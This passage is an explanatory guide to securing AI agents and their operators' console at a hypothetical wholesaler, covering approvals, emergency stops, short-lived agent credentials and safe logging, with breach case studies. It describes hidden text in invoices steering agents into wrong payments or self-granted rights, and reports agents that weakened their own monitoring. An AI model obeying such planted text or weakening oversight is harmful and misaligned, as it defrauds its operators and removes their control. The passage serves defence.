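Suppose each operator has a 1% chance in a given year of being dishonest, deceived or under an attacker's control. If either operator can make a change alone, an attacker needs only one of them:

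1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

If both must agree, and their misfortunes are independent, the attacker needs both:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

The second person makes a bad change about 199 times less likely. But suppose both operators read the change on the same console page, and the page itself has a 1% chance of being false. A false page deceives both at once, so the total becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.01%

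Nearly all of that probability is the chance that the page is false, so a third approver who reads the same page would lower the total only to about 1.0001%.

Other shared weaknesses have a similar effect. If an attacker who has fooled Dana also fools Luis one time in five, perhaps with the same telephone story, the chance of fooling both is 0.2%. That is 20 times the chance for independent approvers.

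Attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. The FBI blames North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transfer. The attackers got into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the web page that Bybit's signers used, and altered the page. They did not steal the signers' keys.

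The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. It showed them a routine transfer between the company's own wallets while sending their hardware devices a different transaction to sign, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, says in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* that all the signers saw the correct destination and the genuine web address. According to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, the security firm Sygnia had found no break-in at Bybit itself when it reported.

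Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an investigator who says the signers approved without checking the full details on their hardware devices. This is true, but the devices showed little that they could check. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers probably saw, and the real and false versions were both long strings of letters and digits. The best clue was one field that read 1 where it usually read 0, but Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with a 1 there in January.

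Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might have prevented the theft. Such a check would have caught the 1 in the transaction. They also argue that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that allowed only ordinary transfers, which a device can describe in plain words.

In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approving on a separate phone was no safer than approving on a trusted screen on the agent's own machine. But they never attacked that screen, so the tests could not show whether the phone would be safer if the screen were compromised. The Bybit attackers did falsify the display. A phone that opened the same altered page would have shown the same false transfer, so a second device helps only if it gets its information by a different route.

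Luis could therefore review changes on a computer that Dana doesn't use, in a tool that reads the stored version directly, instead of opening the same console page. The bank can add another independent check by paying only accounts on a list it holds itself and calling the wholesaler before adding an account. A false console page then cannot cause a payment to a new account.

### The emergency stop

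Stopping the agents should require less proof of identity than any other change to them. An operator usually wants to stop them when something has already gone wrong, and the same problem may have disabled the login, for example by taking down the single sign-on provider. The operator may also have left their security key at home. The international standard for industrial plants, IEC 62443-3-3, similarly states that access control must not prevent essential functions and that the accounts needed for them must not lock.

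A two-person rule would be especially harmful for stopping agents. If each of two operators is independently out of reach 10% of the time, a stop is impossible 1% of the time when either can act alone, but 19% of the time when both must agree.

But making agents easy to stop also makes sabotage easier. Someone who halts the agents for an eight-hour day delays 6,400 invoices, and a rival or an extortionist could do this on the last day of the quarter. An intruder might also stop an agent that detects fraud. Even briefly stopping an agent that controls cooling in a food warehouse could cause irreversible damage.

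At the wholesaler, the case for the easy stop is stronger because a false stop delays payments and will be noticed within minutes, while a stop that fails when Luis needs it can lose money permanently. To limit what a saboteur could gain, the stop control should only pause agents, never delete them or change their settings, and it should alert both operators each time. The bookkeeper could safely have it too. It should still require some login, because otherwise anyone on the internet could pause the agents.

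In the warehouse, "stop" should instead switch control to a simple thermostat, so that cooling continues without the AI agent.

The wholesaler can also stop the agents' payments from outside the console by asking the bank to block their payment key. This works even if an intruder controls the console and has removed the pause button. Luis should agree on the procedure with the bank in advance, including how the bank will know that it's him.

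### Emergency accounts

An emergency account, often called a break-glass account, is a spare administrator account for when normal logins fail. It is most useful when it doesn't depend on the single sign-on provider, because otherwise an outage there would disable it too.

Some companies protect this account with only a password, which they keep in a vault and replace after every use. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions on MFA Enforcement for the Admin Console* advises against this because anyone on the internet can reach the login page. Okta recommends adding a security key. If several administrators may use the account, each should register their own key so that one missing key doesn't lock out the other administrators.

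If nobody can complete MFA in an emergency, Okta's support staff can temporarily allow access to the console with only a password. This is a sensible last resort for an honest customer, but a caller posing as Dana would make the same request, so the console's security depends partly on Okta's help desk.

The wholesaler could keep the key for its emergency account in the office safe and have an alert sent to both operators and the finance director whenever someone uses the account. To be useful when one operator is missing, the account would have to be exempt from two-person approval, which would make it the obvious target for a dishonest operator. Storing the password and the key in separate places, with a different person in charge of each, would restore some of the protection.

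### Why restarting should take more proof

Dana can stop the agents in seconds on suspicion alone, but nobody should restart them without firmer evidence. If an intruder changed the instructions, the restarted agents will again apply the false sentence to 800 invoices an hour. An intruder who sees the agents stop also has an obvious reason to restart them.

Restarting an agent is seldom as urgent as stopping it. Suppliers can usually wait an hour while Luis compares the instructions with the last approved version. A restart after an emergency should therefore need a fresh login, a second person and an approval tied to the exact version that will run. Similarly, resetting the emergency stop button on a factory machine does not start the machine, and someone has to give a separate command.

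Resuming work after an ordinary pause does not require a fresh login or a second person. If Dana pauses a batch while she fixes a printer and the settings have not changed, she can resume it from her normal session.

### Do frequent approvals become automatic?

People who see the same question all day may stop reading it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests as agents spread, and warns that they will approve them by reflex. The push-prompt attacks described earlier exploit the same habit.

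Even a careful approver is vulnerable to numbers. Suppose Luis wrongly accepts one bad request in 20. If an agent under an attacker's control sends him 20 of them, the chance that he accepts at least one is 64%:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In five agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, an agent could raise 20 requests at once, and none of the seven mechanisms where they could measure this set a limit. ASU limits requests by showing one per session at a time, merging duplicates and locking out a requester after three refusals. With Luis's error rate, three requests would give the attacker a 14% chance of success. In the researchers' own simulation, though, floods of requests succeeded every time without the limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. The researchers assumed the simulated approver's error rates, so these figures don't measure how people behave, but they suggest that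 limits alone are a weak defence.

Standing permissions reduce the number of prompts. ASU lets the user tick "allow similar", which covers later actions with the same recipient and a capped amount. In one simulated attack, this cut the attacker's success rate from 20% to zero when the approver was attentive, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one thoughtless tick also approved later actions. South describes a more general conflict, since permission given in advance tends to be broader than the agent needs.

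Another response is to have an AI model read the requests first. Some companies already do this, and the 98% catch rate makes it attractive. At the wholesaler, a model could flag suspicious changes for Luis, who would still decide whether to approve them. If the model approved changes itself, an attacker would need to fool only the model.

The objection is much more serious for individual payments than for changes to the console. If 2% of the wholesaler's invoices exceed $5,000, the agents produce 16 approval requests an hour, or 128 in a working day, and the operators will probably start skimming them. There might be only five changes a month to instructions, permissions and logs. Luis can read those properly, particularly if the wholesaler reduces the number of payment requests. It can do this by approving regular suppliers' known bank accounts once and asking him only about new or altered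 ones.

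## How should agents' own credentials be issued and kept?

An agent should have its own credential, valid for about an hour and only for the systems it needs. It should never have access to the long-lived secrets for outside services. Dana and Luis prove who they are with security keys a few times a day, but billing-07 handles 480 invoices a day and has to identify itself to the ledger and the bank with nobody present.

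### Why MFA does not carry over to an agent

MFA protects Dana because an attacker who learns her PIN still lacks the key in her bag. An agent has no fingerprint or separate device to use as a second factor. If the wholesaler gave billing-07 a password and the secret behind an authenticator app, the software could calculate the six-digit codes, but both secrets would be on the same server, and an intruder who copied one would copy the other. Dana could approve each login with her own key instead, but she would have to keep approving them through the night.

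*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes further differences. Anyone with an agent's files can run a hundred identical copies, all with the same key. An agent's behaviour can't identify it either, because the same input can lead to different actions. Some agents also exist for only a few seconds.

For agents, the replacement for MFA starts with attestation, which is evidence about the running process. Trusted software on the server checks which program is requesting a credential, which account started it and where it is running. If the checks pass, the program gets a short-lived key that grants only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this combination, with a separate cryptographic identity for each agent.

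### Four identities behind one name

The name "billing-07" can refer to a model, a configured agent, a running process or a delegated right. Otsuka and colleagues separate the four because each needs a different kind of proof.

| Identity | In the case of billing-07 | How to identify it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, which many other companies also use | A hash of the model's files | When its developer retrains it |
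| Configured agent | The instructions, tools and rules that Dana and Luis approved | A version number or a hash of the settings | When an operator edits it |
| Running process | The copy that started on one server at nine this morning | A short-lived certificate | At every restart |
| Delegated right | Permission to pay the wholesaler's invoices | An OAuth token | When the company narrows or withdraws it |

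The intruder's sentence about new bank details changes only the configured agent. The process is still the registered program on the right server, so it passes attestation and gets its certificate. The bank also sees a valid right to pay. A stronger certificate would not help, because it authenticates the process and not the instructions it has loaded.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a key proves only that someone possesses it, not who operates the agent or what code it runs. Their design tries to close this gap by using a cryptographic summary of the program as the agent's identity and requiring the agent to prove that it is running that program with the registered settings. They report that checking a proof takes milliseconds. The check could catch an altered instruction, provided the registered summary covers the instructions, but not a poisoned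 invoice, which leaves the program and its settings unchanged.

The wholesaler could get part of the benefit with less work if its certificate system also enforced the rule that agents run only approved instructions. The system would refuse a certificate to any process set up with other instructions.

### Keys, tokens, certificates and borrowed logins

IBM's *What is API authentication?* explains that a static API key often belongs to an application or a project, and that if several users share it, the provider can identify the key but not the user whose copy leaked. If all 40 agents share one bank key, the bank can't tell billing-07 from the others, and blocking the key stops them all.

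OAuth normally uses two tokens. The access token gives access to the service and expires within minutes or hours. The refresh token obtains new access tokens and may last for months, so a thief who takes it has long-term access.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for naming running software and giving it certificates. A stolen certificate is useless without the matching private key. SPIFFE only establishes which process is calling, so a ledger called by the agent billing-07 still needs its own list of what that agent may do.

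The last option is to let the agent borrow a person's login, by giving it Dana's password or session token.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | How to revoke it | Damage if stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Until someone replaces it | Block it, then install a new one everywhere it was in use | Everything the key opens, usually from any computer |
| OAuth tokens | Minutes or hours for access, often months for refresh | Withdraw the permission at the login server; some access tokens work until they expire | The permitted actions, for as long as the refresh token works |
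| SPIFFE certificate | Often about an hour | Delete the registration and wait for expiry, or block the name at each service | The process's rights until expiry, if the thief also has the private key |
| Borrowed human login | As long as the person's password or session | Change the password and close the sessions, which also interrupts the person | Everything the person can do, perhaps including the console |

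SPIFFE certificates are the best choice for systems the wholesaler runs itself. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, already uses SPIFFE with OAuth in production. If an outside bank accepts only OAuth tokens or a static key, the wholesaler should choose OAuth with the narrowest permissions available and keep any static key where the agents can't read it.

Letting an agent use an employee's login is the worst choice. The agent gets rights it doesn't need, its actions appear under the employee's name, and the company has to weaken the employee's MFA so that the agent can sign in.

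### billing-07 from registration to retirement

With SPIFFE and its reference software, SPIRE, the life of billing-07's credential would look like this.

1. **Registration.** Luis adds billing-07 to a registry, with the person responsible for it, the systems it may use, and the program and server it should run on. A second person approves the entry.
2. **Issue.** billing-07 starts without any secret. A SPIRE helper on the server checks which account started the process and which packaged program it is running. If these match the registration, billing-07 gets a certificate for the name spiffe://wholesaler.example/billing-07, valid for one hour.
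3. **Use.** When billing-07 connects to the ledger, each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the private key. The ledger then checks what billing-07 may do.
4. **Renewal.** Before the hour is over, the helper checks the process again and issues a new certificate.
5. **Revocation.** Luis deletes the registration, so billing-07 gets no more certificates. The current one may work for up to an hour, so in an emergency he also blocks the name at the ledger and stops the process.

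A program usually needs a first secret to fetch its other secrets, and people tend to leave that first secret in a file. Issuing the certificate this way removes the need for a first secret, because evidence about the process identifies the program instead. HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets manager, now accepts SPIFFE identities directly.

The registry is useful only if services enforce it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise denying access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running.

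billing-07 might start a second agent to read scanned invoices. That agent should get its own certificate and the right to read invoices but not to pay them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey tokens that enforce this cryptographically, because each holder can add restrictions but can't remove any. Revocation is harder, since the second agent may keep working after Luis has stopped billing-07. One system in the survey, VERA, tracks who authorised whom. When someone withdraws a permission, a shared agent keeps its access only if another valid chain of permission still leads to it.

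Automatic expiry also helps when a company forgets an agent. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders in which 30% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned. Most of these pilots had real credentials that nobody cleaned up. A static key from such a pilot can work for years, while an hourly certificate expires soon after the agent's process stops.

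### A key valid for a year and a key valid for an hour

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its life, a one-year key will stay valid for another six months on average, and a one-hour key for another 30 minutes.

This overstates the benefit, because a company may notice the theft before the year is over. If it notices after 12 days, the benefit is still large, since the thief usually has 288 hours with the one-year key and at most one hour with the other.

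One hour is enough to do serious harm, though. A thief who can send payments straight to the bank doesn't have to work at billing-07's pace of 20 invoices an hour. At one payment of $4,999 a second, the total would be:

3,600 × $4,999 ≈ $18 million

The thief keeps each payment below the $5,000 approval threshold. Larger payments might also go through, because a payment that bypasses the console avoids the threshold if only the console enforces it. If the bank itself limits billing-07 to $50,000 an hour, the thief can't take more than that in an hour. The thief can also copy every record that billing-07 is allowed to read and search the copies for other keys that don't expire.

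A short certificate lifetime protects only against a thief who copies the certificate and leaves the server. An intruder who stays can use each new certificate as it arrives, because billing-07 is still the registered program and keeps passing attestation. Luis has to remove that intruder himself.

Hourly renewal also makes the agents depend on the system that issues their certificates. The 40 agents need about 350,000 certificates a year, and if that system is down for more than an hour, every agent stops. For the wholesaler this means late payments, which is acceptable given the protection. A company whose agents run cooling equipment might choose longer-lived certificates so that the agents can keep working through a longer outage.

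### The theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, intruders used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software firm Salesloft makes for company websites. Customers had given Drift access to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records.

The intrusion began months earlier. According to Salesloft's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruders had access to its account on GitHub, a service that stores program code, between March and June. They later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

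Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruders had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

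Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, as Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* reports. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The 700 includes companies that were only exposed, while the 22 omits any affected companies that did not disclose it.

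The tokens represented permission the customers had already given, so stronger MFA at the customers would not have helped. The intruders did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, since a website chat agent rarely needs to export every support case.

Revoking the tokens did not stop the intruders from using any Amazon key that an employee had pasted into a support case. Customers had little reason to look for such keys at first, because Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift but did not tell them that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). When Salesloft published its account of the intrusion, it still had not explained how the intruders got into GitHub or why the tokens were in that cloud environment, according to CyberScoop.

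A similar breach followed in 2026 at the web host Vercel. An employee had given an AI tool broad OAuth permissions. Password-stealing malware then compromised the tool's maker, and the tool's OAuth token gave attackers a way into Vercel's internal systems, according to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*.

### Keeping the secret away from the agent

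An agent can't leak a key it never receives. In designs that Otsuka and colleagues call token vaults, an intermediary holds the key and the agent has only a handle, a reference that is useless anywhere else. A payment at the wholesaler would work as follows.

1. billing-07 presents its certificate to the intermediary and asks it to pay an invoice.
2. The intermediary checks the certificate, the payee and the amount against its rules.
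3. It adds the bank key and sends the payment to the bank.
4. It passes the bank's answer back to billing-07, without the key.

The intermediary must take the bank's address from its own settings. If billing-07 could choose the address, an attacker could get it to choose the attacker's server, and the intermediary would send the key there.

Some vaults instead give the agent a short-lived token for a single call. This is simpler because the vault doesn't have to carry the traffic, but the agent then holds a token that a thief can copy.

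This arrangement would have stopped two of the attacks described earlier. O'Reilly would have found no plain-text keys in OpenClaw's configuration files, and the Amazon agent would have had no credentials to give up. But hidden text in an invoice can still lead billing-07 to request the wrong payment, and the intermediary will make it if the rules allow. SUDP, one of the designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey, addresses this as ASU does, by carrying out only the exact operation that a user approved.

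The console should let operators replace stored secrets but not read them. Dana never needs to see the bank key, and she can install a new one if she suspects a problem. Because the console won't show the key, an intruder with her session can't copy it and use it after Luis has closed the session.

Replacing a secret can also do harm. An intruder could replace the key to the company's mailbox with the key to their own, and the agents would send invoices from there. Replacing a secret should require a fresh login and a second person's approval. The console should also make users re-enter a secret whenever they change the address it is sent to. Otherwise, an intruder could point the bank connection at another server, press "test" and collect the key.

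### Does the intermediary become a single target?

An intermediary stores in one place the credentials that an attacker would otherwise have to steal one by one. For example, Google analyst Tyler McLellan told reporters that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Whether an intermediary raises or lowers the risk depends on what it replaces. Suppose each of 40 agents has a 1% chance a year of leaking its key, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is:

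1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If 40 agents hold the same bank key, a leak from any one of them exposes everything the key gives access to. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of leaking the key, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. Keeping the key only in an intermediary that also has a 1% chance of leaking it cuts the chance of a leak to 1%.

Suppose each of forty agents has its own key to a fortieth of the access, and each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised. Moving the keys to an intermediary with the same 1% chance doesn't reduce the expected loss, which is 1% of the total either way, but a compromise of the intermediary exposes everything at once. Gathering separate keys therefore makes sense only if the intermediary is safer than an ordinary agent.

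The intermediary can usually be protected better than the agent. It doesn't read invoices or run a language model, so hidden text can't manipulate it directly, and very few people need access to it. The wholesaler can also make stolen keys less useful by having the bank accept the payment key only from the intermediary's network address. The addresses that Larsen and colleagues linked to the Drift thefts include exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A restriction of this kind would have blocked requests from those exit points, but not requests that an intruder sent from inside Drift's own systems.

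The wholesaler should therefore use separate intermediaries for payments and email, and have the bank enforce the hourly limit. Then even an intruder who controls the payment intermediary can't empty the account.

### Agents should have no rights in the console

The console should reject every request made with billing-07's credential. If it accepted them, an attacker could hide text in an invoice that gets billing-07 to raise its own spending limit, remove the approval rule and rewrite the instructions for the other 39 agents. The attacker would then have an operator's powers without needing Dana's security key. ServiceNow's example agent created an administrator account for Costello because the agent had comparable rights.

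Agents can weaken safeguards even without an attacker. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ban agents from changing their own privileges. They also want each delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it, so that an agent can't get round the ban by passing its rights to another agent.

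Even if the console rejects an agent's credential at login, the agent may reach the same settings indirectly. With a database like Lilli's, an agent that could write ordinary data could also rewrite its own instructions. An agent that reads a shared mailbox could open an operator's password-reset link. Luis should check what billing-07 can reach through every system it uses. Billing-07 should also have no access to the administrator API keys that scripts use.

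Some companies will want agents to help run other agents, for example by suggesting clearer instructions. An agent can do this without console rights by submitting a draft for two people to approve.

### How many organisations share keys between agents?

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and that the rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or borrowed human credentials. For these often-quoted figures, they cite *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Gravitee's (2026) announcement of the report describes a survey of 750 technology executives but contains neither figure.

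Other accounts define the 45.6% more narrowly. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), whose headline figure matches Gravitee's, defines it as the share that relies on shared keys for authentication between agents. The Nexus Guard's *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials* uses the same definition, but mentions over 900 respondents and credits a report by AGAT Software.

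The 45.6% figure therefore appears to come from Gravitee, though there is some doubt about who answered and what they were asked. It probably refers only to shared keys used between agents. A team that uses a shared key between two agents may still give each its own credential for the bank, so the figure doesn't show that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys. The other accounts also don't support the idea that all the remaining organisations use human logins. Intelligibberish instead lists 27.2% with authorisation rules written into their own code.

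Other surveys asked different questions. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed professionals for the identity company Strata. Aona AI (2026) reports results from a VentureBeat poll. SecureWorld's figures come from research for the security company Cequence.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | 44% use or plan to use static API keys for agents; 43% usernames and passwords |
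| VentureBeat, reported by Aona AI in July 2026 | 107 companies running agents | 32% give every agent its own managed identity |
| Cequence, reported by SecureWorld in August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | 54.5% require and enforce unique identities; 3% say agents share or inherit credentials |

The shares with separate identities range from 21.9% to 54.5%. Practice may have improved during 2026, but the surveys can't show this because their questions and respondents differed. Respondents may also be too optimistic. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they limited each agent's access to its task.

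Okta's *Securing agentic AI* avoids that problem by examining published software. It looked at files on GitHub that connect security applications to Microsoft Copilot, and found static API keys in 75% and usernames with passwords in 20%. The sample is narrow, and some of those connections may never have been used. Like Strata, Okta sells identity software.

Static credentials are common, but none of these sources gives a reliable figure for how common they are across all organisations. Many companies could not work this out even for their own agents, since only 21% of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents kept an up-to-date agent registry.

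## How can a log refer to a credential without exposing it?

A log can identify a credential by an assigned number or a hash, neither of which anyone can use to log in. If the bank reports that someone has stolen one of the wholesaler's payment keys, Luis can search the log for that key's number or hash to find every payment that used it. If the log contained the key itself, anyone who could read the log could also pay themselves from the company's account.

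Many people can usually read a log, including support staff, the company that stores it and whoever restores the backups. *CWE-532*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that logged secrets give attackers an extra, less protected route to the information. The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, says to remove, mask, hash or encrypt data such as passwords, access tokens, encryption keys and bank account data before logging. *V16*, a chapter of OWASP's standard for checking applications, is stricter about session tokens, allowing them in logs only if they are hashed or masked.

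### Seven kinds of reference

| Reference | What it reveals | Does it survive renewal? | Can other systems match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned key identifier, such as bank-pay-03 | Nothing about the secret | Usually not, since a new key gets a new identifier | Only if they share the list of identifiers |
| A token's own identifier (jti) | Nothing about the secret | No | Yes, if they can read the token |
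| Certificate thumbprint | Nothing secret, because certificates are public | No | Yes |
| Public-key thumbprint | Nothing secret | Yes, if the new certificate keeps the same key pair | Yes, if they use the same method |
| Last few characters | Part of the secret | No | Yes, but different secrets may share them |
| Plain hash of the secret | A guessable secret; nothing useful about a random one | No | Yes |
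| Keyed hash of the secret | Nothing, unless the reader can also use the hashing key | No | Only if they share the hashing key |

The jti is an identifier field in a JSON Web Token (JWT), a kind of signed token. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, uses the jti to name service-account tokens in its logs. According to detection.fyi's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API*, Kubernetes also records the jti when it issues a token, so an investigator can connect the token's use with its creation. A service should check the token's signature before it logs the jti. Otherwise a caller could fill the log with misleading entries by sending forged tokens with billing-07's jti.

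Ahmed (2024), in *Standardizing credential IDs for X.509 client certificates*, told Kubernetes developers that there was no clear standard identifier for certificates and that the discussion had settled on the SHA-256 hash of the whole certificate, known as its thumbprint. The internet standard RFC 8705 uses the same kind of thumbprint to tie an OAuth token to a certificate, so a service can log the value it has just checked.

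A public-key thumbprint covers only the key. RFC 7638 defines one for keys in a common text format. The software takes the fields that define the key, sorts them by name, removes the spaces and hashes the result, so two systems that store the same key with different labels get the same thumbprint.

Some services log a hash of the token. According to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*, each entry for an action outside the website can include the token's SHA-256 hash, the type of login and the token's permissions. An investigator with a copy of a stolen GitHub token can hash it and search the log for the result. Chinmina, a service that issues GitHub tokens, logs the same hash so that its entries can be matched with GitHub's. Companies can also share the hash of a stolen token with each other without sharing the token.

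GitHub's example search uses a hash written in base64. Its instructions produce base64 on a Mac but hexadecimal, a different way of writing the same number, in PowerShell. Luis could search with the wrong format, find nothing and conclude that nobody had used the token. Typing a live token into a command can also save it in the computer's command history, so he should revoke the token first.

A keyed hash mixes a second secret, the hashing key, into the calculation. The secrets manager Vault uses a keyed hash called HMAC for most text values in its audit log. Matching entries across systems is harder with a keyed hash because every system needs the hashing key. HashiCorp's *Audit logging* warns that after an administrator disables a log, nobody can calculate hashes for its old entries, and re-enabling the log creates a new key. An investigator who learns of a stolen token months later may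 then be unable to search the old entries for it.

### When does a hash protect the secret?

A hash is hard to reverse, but an attacker can hash one guess after another until a result matches the log. Whether this works depends on how many guesses the attacker needs. Suppose a graphics card tests ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, a speed that current cards can reach. The time to try every possibility is:

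time = number of possible secrets / 10,000,000,000 per second

| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 10⁶ | 0.0001 seconds |
| Ten-digit bank account number | 10¹⁰ | 1 second |
| Eight random lower-case letters and digits | 36⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹² | Under 5 minutes |
| Random 256-bit key | 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | About 4 × 10⁵⁹ years |

A plain hash therefore protects a random 256-bit key but does very little to protect a bank account number. A long password can be just as weak if it has leaked, because attackers try lists of leaked passwords first. The fixed prefix of an API key adds no protection, so an attacker has to guess only eight characters of a 20-character key if the first 12 are the same for every customer.

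Sekoia, a security company, publishes a sample Kubernetes log entry in which the certificate's hash starts with 9f86d081. Anyone can confirm that this is the SHA-256 hash of the word "test", which is presumably a placeholder, by hashing that word. If the OpenClaw console that accepted the single letter "a" as its token had logged a plain hash of it, anyone reading the log could likewise have found the token by hashing guesses.

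With a keyed hash, the attacker can't test guesses using the log alone. But Luis needs a way to hash a known secret when he investigates, and an intruder could use the same tool to test guesses. In Vault, this tool is an interface that returns the hash of any value sent to it. The wholesaler should let very few people use it and set up an alert for anyone who sends it thousands of values.

Logging the last few characters of a secret reveals part of it. Revealing four characters barely weakens a random 256-bit key, but if the secret is eight random lowercase letters and digits, an attacker has only four left to guess, which is about 1.7 million possibilities.

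### How short can the reference be?

Developers sometimes cut hashes short to keep log entries readable. If they cut too much, two tokens may end up with the same reference, which is called a collision. Among n tokens, with references of b bits, the expected number of colliding pairs is:

n × (n − 1) / (2 × 2ᵇ)

For one million tokens:

32 bits: 1,000,000 × 999,999 / (2 × 2³²) ≈ 116

64 bits: 1,000,000 × 999,999 / (2 × 2⁶⁴) ≈ 0.00000003

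The wholesaler's 40 agents get about 350,000 certificates a year, so it would reach a million in less than three years. If the log identified each of a million tokens by its last four characters, with 64 possible characters in each place, about 30,000 pairs of tokens would be expected to share the same identifier.

Any one search would probably still be correct, because the chance that a particular token shares its 32-bit reference with another of the million is about 1 in 4,300. But in a dispute over who took the money, Luis doesn't want to have to explain that the log entry might belong to another agent.

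Deliberate collisions are a greater danger. An ordinary computer can generate billions of key pairs, so someone who can choose their own pair could find one whose 32-bit thumbprint matches billing-07's. The log should therefore keep the full 256-bit thumbprint, which is 64 hexadecimal digits. The console can display only the first eight digits, as long as searches use all 64.

### A bad and a good log entry for billing-07

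Suppose billing-07 pays an invoice through the intermediary that holds the bank key, and the intermediary writes the log entry. The bad version below records the whole request to the bank, while the good version contains only fields that someone chose in advance.

| Field | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14 | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Request number | None | req-58213, which the bank also records |
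| Agent | "api-user" | billing-07, permanent number 1007 |
| Running process | None | The copy on server-2 that started at 09:00 |
| Instructions | None | Version 48 |
| Agent's credential | None | Certificate, with its full SHA-256 thumbprint |
| Bank key | The complete key, in a request header | Key identifier bank-pay-03 |
| Source address | None | The network address of server-2 |
| Action and result | "Payment, OK" | Pay invoice 20931, $1,240, accepted |
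| Payee | The full bank account number | Supplier 118, with a keyed hash of the account number and a note that it has not changed |

Anyone who reads the bad entry can use the bank key, but the entry doesn't show Luis which agent made the payment. The good entry covers what OWASP calls "when, where, who and what". The request number in the good entry lets him find related entries in other systems without comparing timestamps.

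The last row matters because the intruder in the earlier example diverted payments by changing bank details. If the log left out the account entirely, Luis could not tell which payments had gone to a new one. If it used a plain hash, someone could recover a ten-digit account number in about a second by trying every possible number. A keyed hash lets him see when a supplier's account changes and search for every payment to the same account, without revealing the number to other readers of the log.

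### Why the entry names both the agent and its credential

The agent's identifier should stay the same for years, even though its credential changes every hour. At that rate, billing-07 uses 8,760 certificates in a year. If log entries recorded only a certificate's thumbprint, Luis would have to look up all 8,760 to reconstruct what the agent did that year, and he might not be able to if someone had deleted the agent's registration.

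A log entry with only the agent's name would not tell Luis which credential was used. Suppose an attacker steals the certificate and private key that billing-07 received at nine o'clock. The certificate's thumbprint narrows Luis's search to that hour, in which the agent itself handles about 20 invoices. The log shows the same thumbprint for the agent's payments and the attacker's, so Luis then compares their source addresses.

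The name is also unreliable if an intruder has obtained a second credential for billing-07. Luis can catch this by comparing the thumbprints in the payment log with the record of certificates issued. Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* describes both parts of this check for Kubernetes, a log of every certificate issued and a search for requests that used one. Two certificates for billing-07 on different servers in the same hour would need an explanation. A working certificate that has no issuance record would be worse, since it might mean someone had stolen the key that signs certificates.

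The good entry also identifies the running process because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, thousands of copies of one configured agent can run at once. The permanent number keeps the agents' histories separate if the wholesaler retires billing-07 and later gives the name to a new agent. The events in GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* follow a similar pattern, with fields for the actor's name and numeric identifier and for the token's identifier and hash.

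### How secrets get into logs anyway

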